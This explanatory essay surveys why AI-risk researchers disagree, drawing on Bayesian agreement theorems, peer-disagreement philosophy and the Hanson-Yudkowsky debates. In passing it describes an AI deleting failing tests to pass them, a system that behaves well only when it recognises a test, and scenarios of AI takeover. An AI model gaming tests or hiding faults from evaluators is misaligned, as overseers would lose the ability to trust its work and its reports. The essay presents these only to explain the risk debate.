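# Why researchers who worry about AI risk keep disagreeing: abstract theories, expected futures and confidence

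## Who disagrees about AI risk, and about what?

AI risk, in the narrow sense, is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future away from people. Researchers have argued about it since the early 2000s, at first on mailing lists and blogs, and later inside AI companies, universities and governments. Many of those who have studied it longest know one another and have read the same papers, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe still range from almost zero to near certainty.

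### The vocabulary

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Suppose a company asks a coding program to repair some software until it passes a set of tests. A misaligned program might earn the same score by deleting the tests that fail instead of repairing the software. People can often catch a trick like that today, but researchers worry about systems whose work nobody can check.

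*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual work. A chess engine beats every human player but can do nothing else, whereas an AGI could learn chess, contract law and bookkeeping. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (March 2022), Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Filan that such a definition is not very precise because nobody yet understands how general intelligence works. He hoped the concept would become clearer, as the concept of energy did after the Industrial Revolution began. *Superintelligence* is the usual word for a system far better than humans at almost everything.

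*Recursive self-improvement* happens when an AI system improves the process of building AI systems, so that each gain speeds up the next. For example, a model that writes faster training software helps its developers build a stronger model, which then writes even better training software. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) mentions a possible recent upward bend in the curve of AI progress, visible "if you squint", as developers start to use AI to speed up AI development.

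In this debate, *consequentialism* is the claim that minds choose actions by the outcomes they predict, not the ethical theory that philosophers call by the same name. A very simple example is a satellite-navigation program that compares routes by expected arrival time and finds another when a road closes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarizes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a consequentialist process as one that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". Yudkowsky holds that any AI able to change the course of history would need such a process, and that the process is dangerous by default.

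*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff would be fast if the first AGI appeared in January and outclassed all of human science by March, and slow if the same progress took ten years of steadily better products. According to *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast, so even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by historical standards. Larsen finds the dividing line arbitrary. He also complains that people use the term to imply other beliefs, for example that a slow takeoff makes alignment much easier.

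A *mainline forecast* is the course of events a person expects by default. Someone who packs for a sunny weekend but brings an umbrella in case it rains has a mainline forecast of sun. Two researchers may both think a catastrophe is possible when only one of them expects it.

### The parties

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, both expect catastrophe by default. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as arguing that life on Earth ends if AI companies succeed in building machines smarter than humans at everything. Yudkowsky was already pessimistic in April 2022, when he wrote in a post that it was obvious humanity would not solve alignment (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

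Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares has softened his position since. In August 2026, Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, a former AI-lab researcher who is now chief scientist at an organisation named Resolution. Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). A month later, Soares told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that the most likely result of the present race is human extinction as a side effect, much as people have wiped out other species without hating them (published in Italian in Secondo Piano News, *Perché l'IA è pericolosa?*, 2026). His forecast is conditional on someone building a superintelligence, and he thinks a global agreement to stop is still possible. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026, Yudkowsky argued for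 a treaty restricting the specialised hardware that trains and runs frontier AI.

Christiano also takes the danger seriously but is far less certain about the outcome. He led alignment work at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. He now runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026, he guessed that there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. His overall probability of an AI takeover is similar, though he explains that the match is partly a coincidence. A takeover could still happen if the methods work in principle but developers apply them badly, and it could be avoided if the methods fail but researchers find others in time.

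Christiano's sense of urgency has grown a good deal. In 2021, according to MIRI's summary, he expected developers to scale up existing technology over the coming decades, with gradual and predictable effects. In November 2026, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. Someone can expect a gradual takeoff and still think it may happen soon.

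Ngo set out his position in 2021 and 2022. He told Yudkowsky that he felt "fairly uncertain over a broad range of possibilities" about how hard alignment would be, and that evidence from the previous decade pointed towards an easier problem. He expected a noticeable ramp-up to AGI but could not say whether it would last more than a couple of years, and he doubted that governments would react fast enough without preparation. Like Ngo, Rohin Shah, who was at DeepMind when he joined the same debates, regarded misalignment as a serious risk but did not treat catastrophe as the default. In November 2021, he and Yudkowsky discussed why good behaviour might carry over to new situations less readily than ability does, a technical worry that both took seriously.

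Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has doubted a sudden leap in AI ability since he and Yudkowsky debated it on a shared blog in 2008. He expects ability to grow through many separate improvements across many firms, with no single system getting far ahead of the rest. As Yudkowsky remembers it, Hanson thought AI would need training in one specific domain after another, with little carry-over between them. That is an opponent's paraphrase, but it broadly fits Hanson's view.

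The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025, are further towards the low end. They see AI as a powerful tool, like electricity or the internet, that spreads through the economy over decades and that people can control by ordinary means. Many superforecasters, generalists whom researchers select for their record on short-range questions, also give very low probabilities of catastrophe.

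Some people have moved between these positions. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress.

### The 2021 conversations

The fullest record of the dispute comes from the autumn of 2021, when MIRI opened several channels on the chat service Discord and invited researchers from other organisations to argue there. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in the first session, on 5 September, with Soares as moderator. Christiano and Yudkowsky then argued at length about takeoff, joined by Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report forecasting when AGI would arrive, and the researcher Carl Shulman. The final log, from 6 to 14 November, records a discussion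 between Shah and Yudkowsky. Holden Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn, Beth Barnes and Rob Bensinger also took part in some of the discussions.

The participants typed their arguments live, in sessions that could last for hours. Ngo and Soares kept running summaries in shared documents, where others commented on them. Before MIRI published the logs, the editors fixed typos, moved a few messages for clarity and removed some names on request, but they cut no substantive content. After the last instalment came out, Christiano, Ngo, Shah, Soares and Yudkowsky took questions from the public on 2 March 2022, as announced in *AI views and disagreements AMA*.

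The raw logs include false starts that a joint paper would have removed. Yudkowsky noted afterwards that he had come with things to say while Ngo had come with questions, so some of Yudkowsky's early replies look evasive. He also asked readers not to summarise any of his arguments as the "main" one, because what he says in a conversation depends on where the other person gets stuck. A summary that names his central argument is therefore a guess about his thinking. His request is fair, and it affects how much weight to give any single quotation from the logs.

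Two limits matter more. All the participants already worked on AI risk or thought it important, and none considered the risk low, so the logs only show disagreement among people who were worried. The logs are also old for this field. The speakers used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as their example of what AI could do.

Yudkowsky opened the first session by saying that the question ought to be settled and that he hoped to settle it fully that day. He opened his 2026 debate with Irving by proposing to resolve all their disagreements within the hour, and the audience laughed.

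### Four things to disagree about

People who argue about AI risk can differ over facts, forecasts, standards of evidence or values, and one conversation often mixes all of them.

Disputes over facts concern what AI systems do now. Christiano wrote in August 2026 that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. Earlier that year, the blog Windows on Theory had reported that, by several measures, models become more aligned as they become more capable. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Christiano describes how aligned models are now, while the blog describes how alignment changes with capability. The blog also says that the improvement has not kept pace with the rising stakes. More testing can narrow disagreements like this one.

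In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discuss the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. Both consider this difference fairly small and think the situation calls for a serious plan. But Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Current systems seem mostly nice, and the two also disagree about how much that matters for predicting the behaviour of far stronger ones.

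A less visible dispute concerns what evidence ought to change a person's mind. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and faulted it for a lack of evidence. They also complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer, so they treated the book as the closest thing to one. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that a person without a deep theory of intelligence will make predictable errors about which abilities occur together. He treats such a theory as evidence about machines that do not exist yet, while his critics want observations. More data about today's models will not settle this dispute by itself, because the two sides would interpret the data differently.

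Values concern which outcomes are bad and how much risk is worth running. In November 2026, the commentator Prakash Narayanan (not the Narayanan of "AI as Normal Technology") gave Shapira an unusually clear example in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He allows a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body for a silicon substrate, yet he puts the probability of doom by that year at "literally zero". Many people would count the first outcome as doom. Values also determine how long a person would delay cures for cancer and ageing to make extinction less likely. Soares accepts that many AI developers sincerely hope for these cures.

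Values strongly influence what people want governments to do, but they cannot explain why two people give different probabilities to the same event. Disputes about present systems can at least be investigated by examining those systems. People who have read the same papers disagree mostly about forecasts and standards of evidence, which are the main subjects here.

### The size of the gap

The numbers below don't all measure the same thing, and the third column is as important as the last. Yudkowsky's figure comes from a critic. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the 2025 book, disputes his argument for a takeover probability above 98% but grants that a takeover is plausible.

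| Who | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, as his critic reads him | 2025 | AI takeover | above 98% |
| Christiano | August 2026 | AI takeover, no end date | roughly 20–30% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | nearer 10% than 1% |
| Dalrymple | January 2026 | human extinction caused by AI | 5–8% |
| Prakash Narayanan | November 2026 | doom by 2050 | 0% |

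Percentages understate some of these disagreements, because probabilities near zero look alike, as do those near 100%. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, show the differences better. Taking 98% for Yudkowsky gives odds of 49 to 1 in favour, and taking 25% for Christiano, the middle of his range, gives odds of 3 to 1 against, so the two differ by a factor of about 150. Christiano differs by a factor of about 280 from the sceptical forecasters in a structured debate, who gave 0.12%, while the worried side ended at 20%. These people were not all answering the same question, so the comparison is rough, but on a logarithmic scale of odds Yudkowsky is nearly as far from Christiano as Christiano is from the sceptics.

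## Should reasonable people who share their evidence end up agreeing?

Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagree widely after all their arguments. Many people would expect two careful thinkers who share what they know to end up mostly agreeing, and would suspect one of them of being stubborn if they didn't. Economists have proved a version of this idea, but only under strong assumptions.

The proof concerns Bayesians, idealised people who hold a probability for every claim and revise it by Bayes' rule. A *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For example, if the evidence is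 four times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, a person who starts at 50% (even odds) moves to 80% (odds of 4 to 1).

### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two Bayesians with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. Having the same prior means they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. *Common knowledge* means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Two people who trust each other meet this condition by telling each other their posteriors, and they don't have to reveal the evidence behind them.

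To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Alice's private information divides the set of possible worlds that fit this common knowledge into parts, and she knows which part contains the actual world. Her probability of rain must be 70% in every part, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge, so it is also 70% over the whole set. Bob's information divides the same set differently, but by the same reasoning his probability over the whole set is 40%. If they share a prior, they must assign rain the same probability over the whole set, so Alice and Bob cannot be in this position.

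Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, without either making a mistake. Aumann showed this with four equally likely states, which can be pictured as an ace, a king, a queen and a jack. Someone draws one card, and Alice and Bob each judge how likely it is to be the ace or the jack. Suppose it is the ace. Alice is told whether the card is from the pair ace and king or the pair queen and jack, so her probability is 1/2 either way. Bob is told only whether the card is the jack. It isn't, so his probability is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his. As far as he can tell, the card could be the queen, and then Alice wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

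They can fix this by talking. Once Bob announces 1/3, they both know the card is not the jack. If Alice had heard "queen or jack", she would now be sure it was the queen and would announce zero. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Bob rules out the queen and moves to 1/2 as well.

A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people privately toss the same coin and then report their probability that the next toss will be heads. One says 2/3 and the other says 1/3. Either could have tossed the coin once or many times, so each may be inclined to trust their own tosses more. The theorem still implies that if they keep revising and announcing their probabilities, they will end up with the same number.

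### How much they would have to say

Such a conversation need not take long. Aaronson shows in *The Complexity of Agreement* that if Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current estimates, they need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much either of them knows. He had first guessed that people disagree because reaching agreement would take too long, but found that this was not the reason. According to Cowen and Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), after two Bayesians exchange about a thousand bits, there is less than a 10% chance that they differ by more than 10%. A thousand bits is roughly 125 typed characters, far less than the participants in the 2021 conversations typed in an evening, though most of what they typed was not updated estimates.

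The computation needed to reach agreement is a bigger obstacle than the conversation. Aaronson also designed a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate perfect Bayesians, but the time it takes grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when δ and ε are both 10%. He called the procedure impractical, though he expected others to improve it.

People can also agree without being right. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) stresses that Aaronson's result concerns only agreement. Suppose Alice sees one coin, Bob sees another, and the question is whether the two match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once and would learn nothing by repeating the number. If they described their coins to each other, they would know the answer. Researchers who share only their probabilities can likewise miss a good deal of each other's evidence.

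Real arguments differ noticeably from Bayesian ones. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5% chance, and Alice, having heard him, says 90%. If Bob is a Bayesian with the same prior, a result of Hanson's that Aaronson uses implies that Alice should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. Her 90% already takes account of his doubts, and he should realise this. Most people in her position would instead expect him to move only to 10% or 15%. When people can predict that an opponent will stay on the same side of them, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed.

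### Cowen and Hanson's charge of dishonesty

Cowen and Hanson reviewed work that relaxes the assumptions behind Aumann's result and found that most of them matter little. People need not be certain that they heard each other correctly, because a small chance of misunderstanding allows only a small disagreement. The result also holds for people with many biases, provided that some part of their mind treats its own first impressions as data to correct. The exception is the assumption of a common prior, because Bayesians with different priors can disagree indefinitely even when they know that they disagree.

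Cowen and Hanson suggest that people may disagree about almost everything because they start with the prior that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Someone with such a prior can dismiss any opponent as the weaker thinker, yet people complain when others do this. Cowen and Hanson therefore call typical disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break standards of reasoning to which they hold others, not that they lie. They deliberately leave open whether such disagreements are irrational, because that depends on which differences in priors are rational.

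Cowen and Hanson also estimated how rare honest truth-seekers must be. If one person in ten thousand were an honest truth-seeker, and each of two billion people had a hundred long conversations with random others, about a thousand pairs should have found each other and stopped disagreeing on topics where self-flattery matters. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pairs outside cult-like or fan-like relationships, but they had no systematic way to look for them and admit that this is hard to establish. The surveys are firmer evidence, but only of a general tendency, so they cannot show that conceit is behind any particular dispute.

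Hanson co-wrote the paper, and its acknowledgements thank Yudkowsky for comments, yet Hanson and Yudkowsky did not end up agreeing when they debated AI four years later, in 2008. Cowen and Hanson had already noticed that academics who accept the theory still disagree, and took this as a sign that people do not fundamentally seek the truth.

Aaronson instead rejected the common prior, even as an idealisation, after finding that communication was not the obstacle to agreement. He argued that Sunday school lessons to some extent give five-year-olds their priors, rather than evidence for updating a shared prior over all possible religions. Hanson replies that a person whose prior came from an accident of birth or upbringing has no good reason to favour it over someone else's. Aaronson accepts that Alice can calculate what she would believe with Bob's prior, but denies that she must therefore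 believe it. He thinks that more than one prior may be rational, though not that every prior is.

Aumann himself noted that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities, which might count against the view that all such disagreements come from having different information. He did not think this conclusive, because people can respect one another's judgement and still suspect a systematic bias.

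### The same observations, read differently

People can have different priors, and they can also disagree about what an observation means. Let H be the claim that present training methods fail on very capable systems. Alice starts out 90% confident in H, and Bob 10%. They then make five independent observations of an AI system behaving well.

Suppose both think that each observation is half as likely if H is true as if it is false. Five observations then multiply the odds of H by 1/32. Alice's odds fall from 9:1 to 9:32, a probability of about 22%, and Bob's fall from 1:9 to 1:288, or about 0.35%. Alice's odds are still 81 times Bob's, but both are now much less confident in H. After ten observations both would put H below 1%, and for most purposes they would no longer disagree.

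Suppose Alice thinks good behaviour is equally likely whether or not H is true. She might reason that today's systems are too weak to show the failure, or that a system that can recognise a test would behave well in it regardless. Her likelihood ratio is 1, so she stays at 90% while Bob still falls to 0.35%. They saw the same five events, and both applied Bayes' rule correctly. Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement about how much the niceness of current systems matters is partly of this kind.

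The same evidence can even push people in opposite directions. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes two people who hear a source argue that humans are changing the climate. One thinks the source's statements tend to be true and the other thinks they tend to be false, so the more the source argues, the further apart they move. If Alice thought good behaviour was twice as likely if H were true as if it were false, perhaps because training that hides faults leaves fewer visible, the five observations would raise her confidence in H to 99.65%.

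| How they read each observation | Alice, starting at 90% | Bob, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both: half as likely if H is true | 22% | 0.35% |
| Alice: equally likely either way; Bob: half as likely | 90% | 0.35% |
| Alice: twice as likely if H is true; Bob: half as likely | 99.65% | 0.35% |
| Both: unsure whether the tests can reveal a failure | 82% | 5% |

In the last row, Alice and Bob read the evidence in exactly the same way. Both think a system will certainly behave well if the training methods work. If the methods fail, they see a 50% chance that each test is a coin flip and a 50% chance that the system behaves well in every test anyway. Five good results then multiply the odds of H by about 0.52. A thousand more would lower that figure only to 0.5, and neither person would move by even one more percentage point, because good results can rule out only the kind of failure that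 tests reveal.

### Small doubts that never go away

If Alice and Bob had only a 1% doubt about the tests, unlimited good results would bring her to about 8% and him to about 0.1%. Their small doubt leaves only a small disagreement, but Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that a small doubt can also leave a large one. In the standard model, people know how signals relate to the truth and eventually agree however different their priors. For every such model, they constructed a form of doubt that can be as small as one likes and still leave two people permanently far apart.

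In a version of their main example, Alice and Bob watch an endless public series of signals about whether a claim is true. Alice expects 70% of the signals to be correct and Bob expects 71%, each within a very narrow margin, and both allow a tiny chance that the signals are uninformative. Suppose that 70% of the signals point to "true". Alice becomes almost certain of the claim. After enough signals, Bob can't attribute the missing percentage point to chance, so he concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to his prior. Both can foresee something like this, so each is nearly sure that they will learn the truth and the other will not. If their priors were 1/3 and 2/3, their final probabilities would differ by at least about 1/3 whatever the signals were.

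Few real people have expectations that precise, but the general point is more realistic. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for nuclear residue in a country suspected of having a secret weapons programme. Residue at three sites would be close to proof. If the inspectors found it everywhere, they would start to suspect their instruments. More of the same evidence can therefore make people doubt what it means.

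The result has limits. In one standard family of cases, agreement breaks down when people's doubts have heavy tails, meaning that the probability they give to a surprise shrinks slowly as the surprise gets larger, but it survives when the tails are thin, as in a bell curve. The paper also shows that if the doubts are small enough, people's beliefs come close together for long periods before they drift apart. The result is also about endless data, and AI researchers have very little data about highly capable systems. They can learn more from the fact that Alice and Bob come to agree on how often each signal will appear in future but still disagree about the claim itself. Two researchers could likewise make identical forecasts of next year's test results without agreeing on H.

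The economists Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) observe in *Diverging Opinions* that people in practice also often draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence and disagree more over time.

### Deep disagreement

Alice and Bob at least share the rules of probability, but philosophers have also studied disputes in which people share less. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), Fogelin argued that ordinary arguments work because the people in them already accept many of the same things, including what would settle the question. Two people who disagree about the fastest route to a town can look at a map, since both trust maps. In a *deep disagreement*, people's framework propositions clash. These are the background beliefs they rely on when they argue. Fogelin drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's late work, and his examples of deep disagreement included abortion. He argued that such disputes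 "undercut the conditions essential to arguing", so the people in them can only turn to non-rational persuasion.

Fogelin's claim alarmed teachers of critical thinking, whose subject depends on the value of argument. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, told them there was "no cause for alarm". He thought people could create common ground as they talk, by going back to points neither disputes and working forward from there. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Richard Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argued that deep disagreements have rational resolutions. He held that people can assess framework propositions like any other claim, and that if the reasons on each side balance, both should suspend judgement. Suspending judgement would be a rational resolution even though it would leave the original question open.

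These replies do not all address the same argument. According to Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, Fogelin's pessimism could rest on the nature of framework propositions, which would put them beyond rational argument, or on the lack of common ground between two particular people. Feldman answers the claim about framework propositions, but someone could accept his answer and still doubt that two people with almost nothing in common will resolve their disagreement. Barris (2018) thinks the critics have missed that Fogelin's point also applies to the standards of argument they use against him, though Barris too believes that unexpected rational resolutions are possible.

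Most of the dispute over AI risk is not deep in this sense. The researchers accept the same mathematics and experimental results, and they can usually tell when an argument has failed. They come closest to a clash of frameworks when they argue about what should count as evidence, such as whether a theory of intelligence must make successful advance predictions before anyone relies on it. Even there, each side understands the other's reasons, so Lugg's description fits better than Fogelin's.

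### When an equal disagrees

Philosophers also ask what a person should do on learning that an *epistemic peer* disagrees. An epistemic peer is someone who has the same evidence and is just as good at assessing it.

On the conciliatory view, disagreeing with a peer is itself a reason to move towards the peer's opinion. David Christensen gave the example in 2007 of friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each share is $43, and another, who is just as good at sums, gets $45. The first should become much less confident in her answer, even if it is correct. Adam Elga defended a precise version, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement*, also in 2007. Before the disagreement arises, a person should estimate how likely she would be to be right if she and her peer disagreed. If her estimate is 50%, she must keep to it afterwards and cannot treat her disputed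 conclusion as evidence that she is the better judge.

Thomas Kelly defended the steadfast view, on which the evidence itself matters most. Suppose the evidence supports 20%. Alice assesses it properly and says 20%, while Bob is careless and says 80%. If both moved to 50%, as conciliation requires, Alice would abandon a correct answer because Bob made a mistake, and the two would count as equally reasonable. This objection is serious because conciliation ignores how well each of them reasoned to begin with. Kelly later gave peers' opinions some weight, but as one part of the total evidence. Able philosophers also reject conciliation, so people who apply it to itself should become less confident in it. Elga accepted that its defenders have to make an exception for the view itself.

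The steadfast view has an equally serious problem. Alice cannot tell from how sure she feels whether she is the one who reasoned well, because careless people usually feel sure too. Elga pointed out that if Alice always favoured her own verdict, she would conclude that she is the better judge without having checked anything except her own opinions. If she and Bob judged a hundred close horse races and differed on forty, for example, she would come to believe that Bob was wrong in most of the forty.

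Conciliation seems right for disagreements over a restaurant bill, because each person can judge the other's record without relying on the disputed sum. Elga himself discussed a harder case, in which two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion and many related moral and factual questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those questions, so she has no reason to regard Beth as a peer on abortion. Disagreements about AI risk are hard in a similar way, since Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how minds work and which evidence matters as well as about the probability of catastrophe. The equal weight view therefore offers them much less guidance, though this reasoning also makes it easy for each side to dismiss the other.

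Cowen and Hanson warned that even people who want to compromise can disagree about where the middle is. If we treat Yudkowsky's 98% and Christiano's 25% as answers to the same question, their simple average is about 62%, but averaging their log odds gives 80%. Adding the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% as a third estimate changes those figures to 41% and 21%. In practice, few people seem to look for a middle. Oktar and colleagues cite research in which roughly 90% of people did not question their views when they thought about how much others disagreed.

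### Agreement that hides different models

People can also agree for different reasons. Oktar and colleagues distinguish differences in people's judgements from differences in the mental models behind them. They call the second kind "misalignment", but not in the sense used for AI systems. Their main example is astronomy in Galileo's time. Galileo placed the Sun at the centre of the universe and Pope Urban VIII placed the Earth there, but early versions of the two systems gave very similar predictions of where the planets would appear. If someone had asked both men for the probability of an eclipse on a given date, they would have seemed to agree.

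More data of the usual sort did not resolve the disagreement. Observers saw that the stars looked the same size all year. Supporters of an Earth-centred universe concluded that the Earth's distance from the stars does not change, while supporters of a Sun-centred one concluded that the stars are too far away for the Earth's motion to make a visible difference.

This is a formal argument with a historical case, not an experiment, but a simple calculation shows that the same thing can happen with probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose Alice and Bob both put the chance of an AI takeover at 25%. Alice thinks there is a 25% chance that alignment methods will fail, and that a takeover would certainly follow. Bob is certain that the methods will fail but thinks there is a 75% chance that people will contain the failure. In a survey, they would appear to agree. If the methods then failed, Alice would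 raise her estimate to 100% and Bob would stay at 25%. Before that, Alice would work on better methods and Bob on containment.

Noticing that someone has a different model of a subject is harder than noticing a wrong answer. Oktar and colleagues cite a study of tutoring in which teachers were fairly good at tracking which facts their students knew, but much worse at recognising that a student had a different picture of the whole subject, such as a circulatory system without the lungs. They recommend looking for observations that the rival models predict differently. Astronomers eventually found such an observation in the phases of Venus, which ruled out the old Earth-centred system but were compatible with Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth.

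## How much can a general theory of intelligence tell us about future AI?

Nobody can observe a superintelligence to test predictions about it, so people who forecast what one would do often argue from a *high-level abstraction*, a general concept such as optimisation or goal-pursuit that covers many different things. They point to a pattern that holds in the known cases, claim that AGI will be another case, and conclude that the pattern will hold for AGI too.

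For example, humans are better than other animals at planning towards goals, and they have taken over most of the habitats they wanted. If AGI plans towards goals better than humans do, humans should expect to lose their habitat in turn. Researchers in this debate disagree about whether AGI will be like humans in the ways that led humans to take over those habitats, though hardly any dispute that humans did so.

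### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In November 2008, Hanson asked readers of the blog he shared with Yudkowsky to imagine UberTool, a company with a set of tools that help improve one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson wanted to know why anyone would find a self-improving AI more plausible than UberTool.

Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed mainly because his team's output did not improve the team's own abilities fast enough.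 *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts.

Hanson grouped the arrival of humans, farming and industry as sudden increases in the speed of growth, and he expected machine intelligence to resemble them. He denied that he was arguing from a loose resemblance. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", he held that all prediction involves ignoring some information in favour of more relevant information. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Abstraction, Not Analogy*, an abstraction succeeds if it captures the important details.

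In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied that the choice of group largely determines the conclusion. He contrasted two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that it killed other people. The other is to know how a chemical in hemlock disrupts the junction between nerves and muscles, which would support the prediction even if nobody had ever drunk it. He thought people need this kind of causal knowledge to choose an abstraction. Hanson had suggested judging whether a hammer belongs in a tool kit by its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that a very thin ten-foot pin has little volume but would still be a nuisance to carry. People realise that shape matters when they picture putting the pin in the kit.

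Hanson answered that his abstractions came from research on economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. He made this a general rule in "Test Near, Apply Far", published on 3 December. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far* summarises the rule as a warning against inventing abstractions that deal only with distant things. An abstraction should first prove useful on things people can observe. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky wanted people to trust new, untested abstractions because AI was too unusual for the old ones, even though an unusual subject does not make an untested idea more reliable.

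Yudkowsky replied the next day with "Underconstrained Abstractions". In the exchange that followed, he asked Hanson whether chips would have kept improving at their usual pace if the computers of 1970 could already run a human-level researcher in real time. If chip speed doubles every two years, that could be because a doubling takes two calendar years or because it takes two years of researchers' thinking. Human researchers think at a constant speed, so both rules fit the historical record. If the researchers ran on the chips they were designing, however, the first rule would still give a doubling every two years, while under the second the doublings would take two years, then one year, then six months. Any number of doublings would then take less than four years in total. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but testing the rules on past chips could not show which one to use.

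This example weakens Hanson's rule, because two abstractions can pass the same tests on familiar cases but give different predictions about unfamiliar ones. It does not show that Yudkowsky's alternative is right. Letting people declare their subject too unusual for comparison is also risky. In the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, one speaker argues that by watching many people sleep, you can learn a good deal about how the next person will sleep, less about how a cat will, and even less about death. The other asks whether every software manager will now claim that his project differs from other projects as much as a cat differs from a human.

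### Recursive self-improvement and deep learning

Yudkowsky's strongest argument against Hanson was that recursive self-improvement would be very fast. Over the next decade, deep learning (training large neural networks on large amounts of data) made AI much more capable while humans were still doing the research.

Ngo raised this issue in 2021, in the second log of his conversations with Yudkowsky. They discussed whether Yudkowsky's early work relied too much on the idea of self-improvement and paid too little attention to how such abstractions become "messier" in the real world. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was now relying too much on consequentialism in the same way. They agreed that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but Ngo thought other factors might shape events more before anyone built one.

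Yudkowsky said that deep learning had changed his views a lot, as had AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go. But he thought his mistake had been to make a correct argument about the wrong subject, not to use a messy abstraction. He compared himself to founders who worry about how their app will cope with a million users, and then fail because they cannot hire enough programmers to build it. The founders may have been right about everything that happens at a million users. Similarly, he could still be right about what self-improvement would do, although developers had first found a more boring way to make AI powerful, by running their methods on thousands of specialised chips.

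Ngo thought this distinction was mostly a matter of words. Yudkowsky disagreed, because someone who argues badly about the right subject needs to learn a different lesson from someone who argues well about the wrong one. He also said that Ngo had misread his old work, where he had always presented self-improvement as the way an already advanced AGI would get much further, and never as the way AI would reach human level. He still thinks self-improvement matters, because it means that people who lose control of a sufficiently smart AGI will not get a second chance. In a later discussion with Christiano, Soares was a little more self-critical, guessing that he or Yudkowsky, or both, had confused the threshold for self-improvement with other points at which an AI's abilities might jump.

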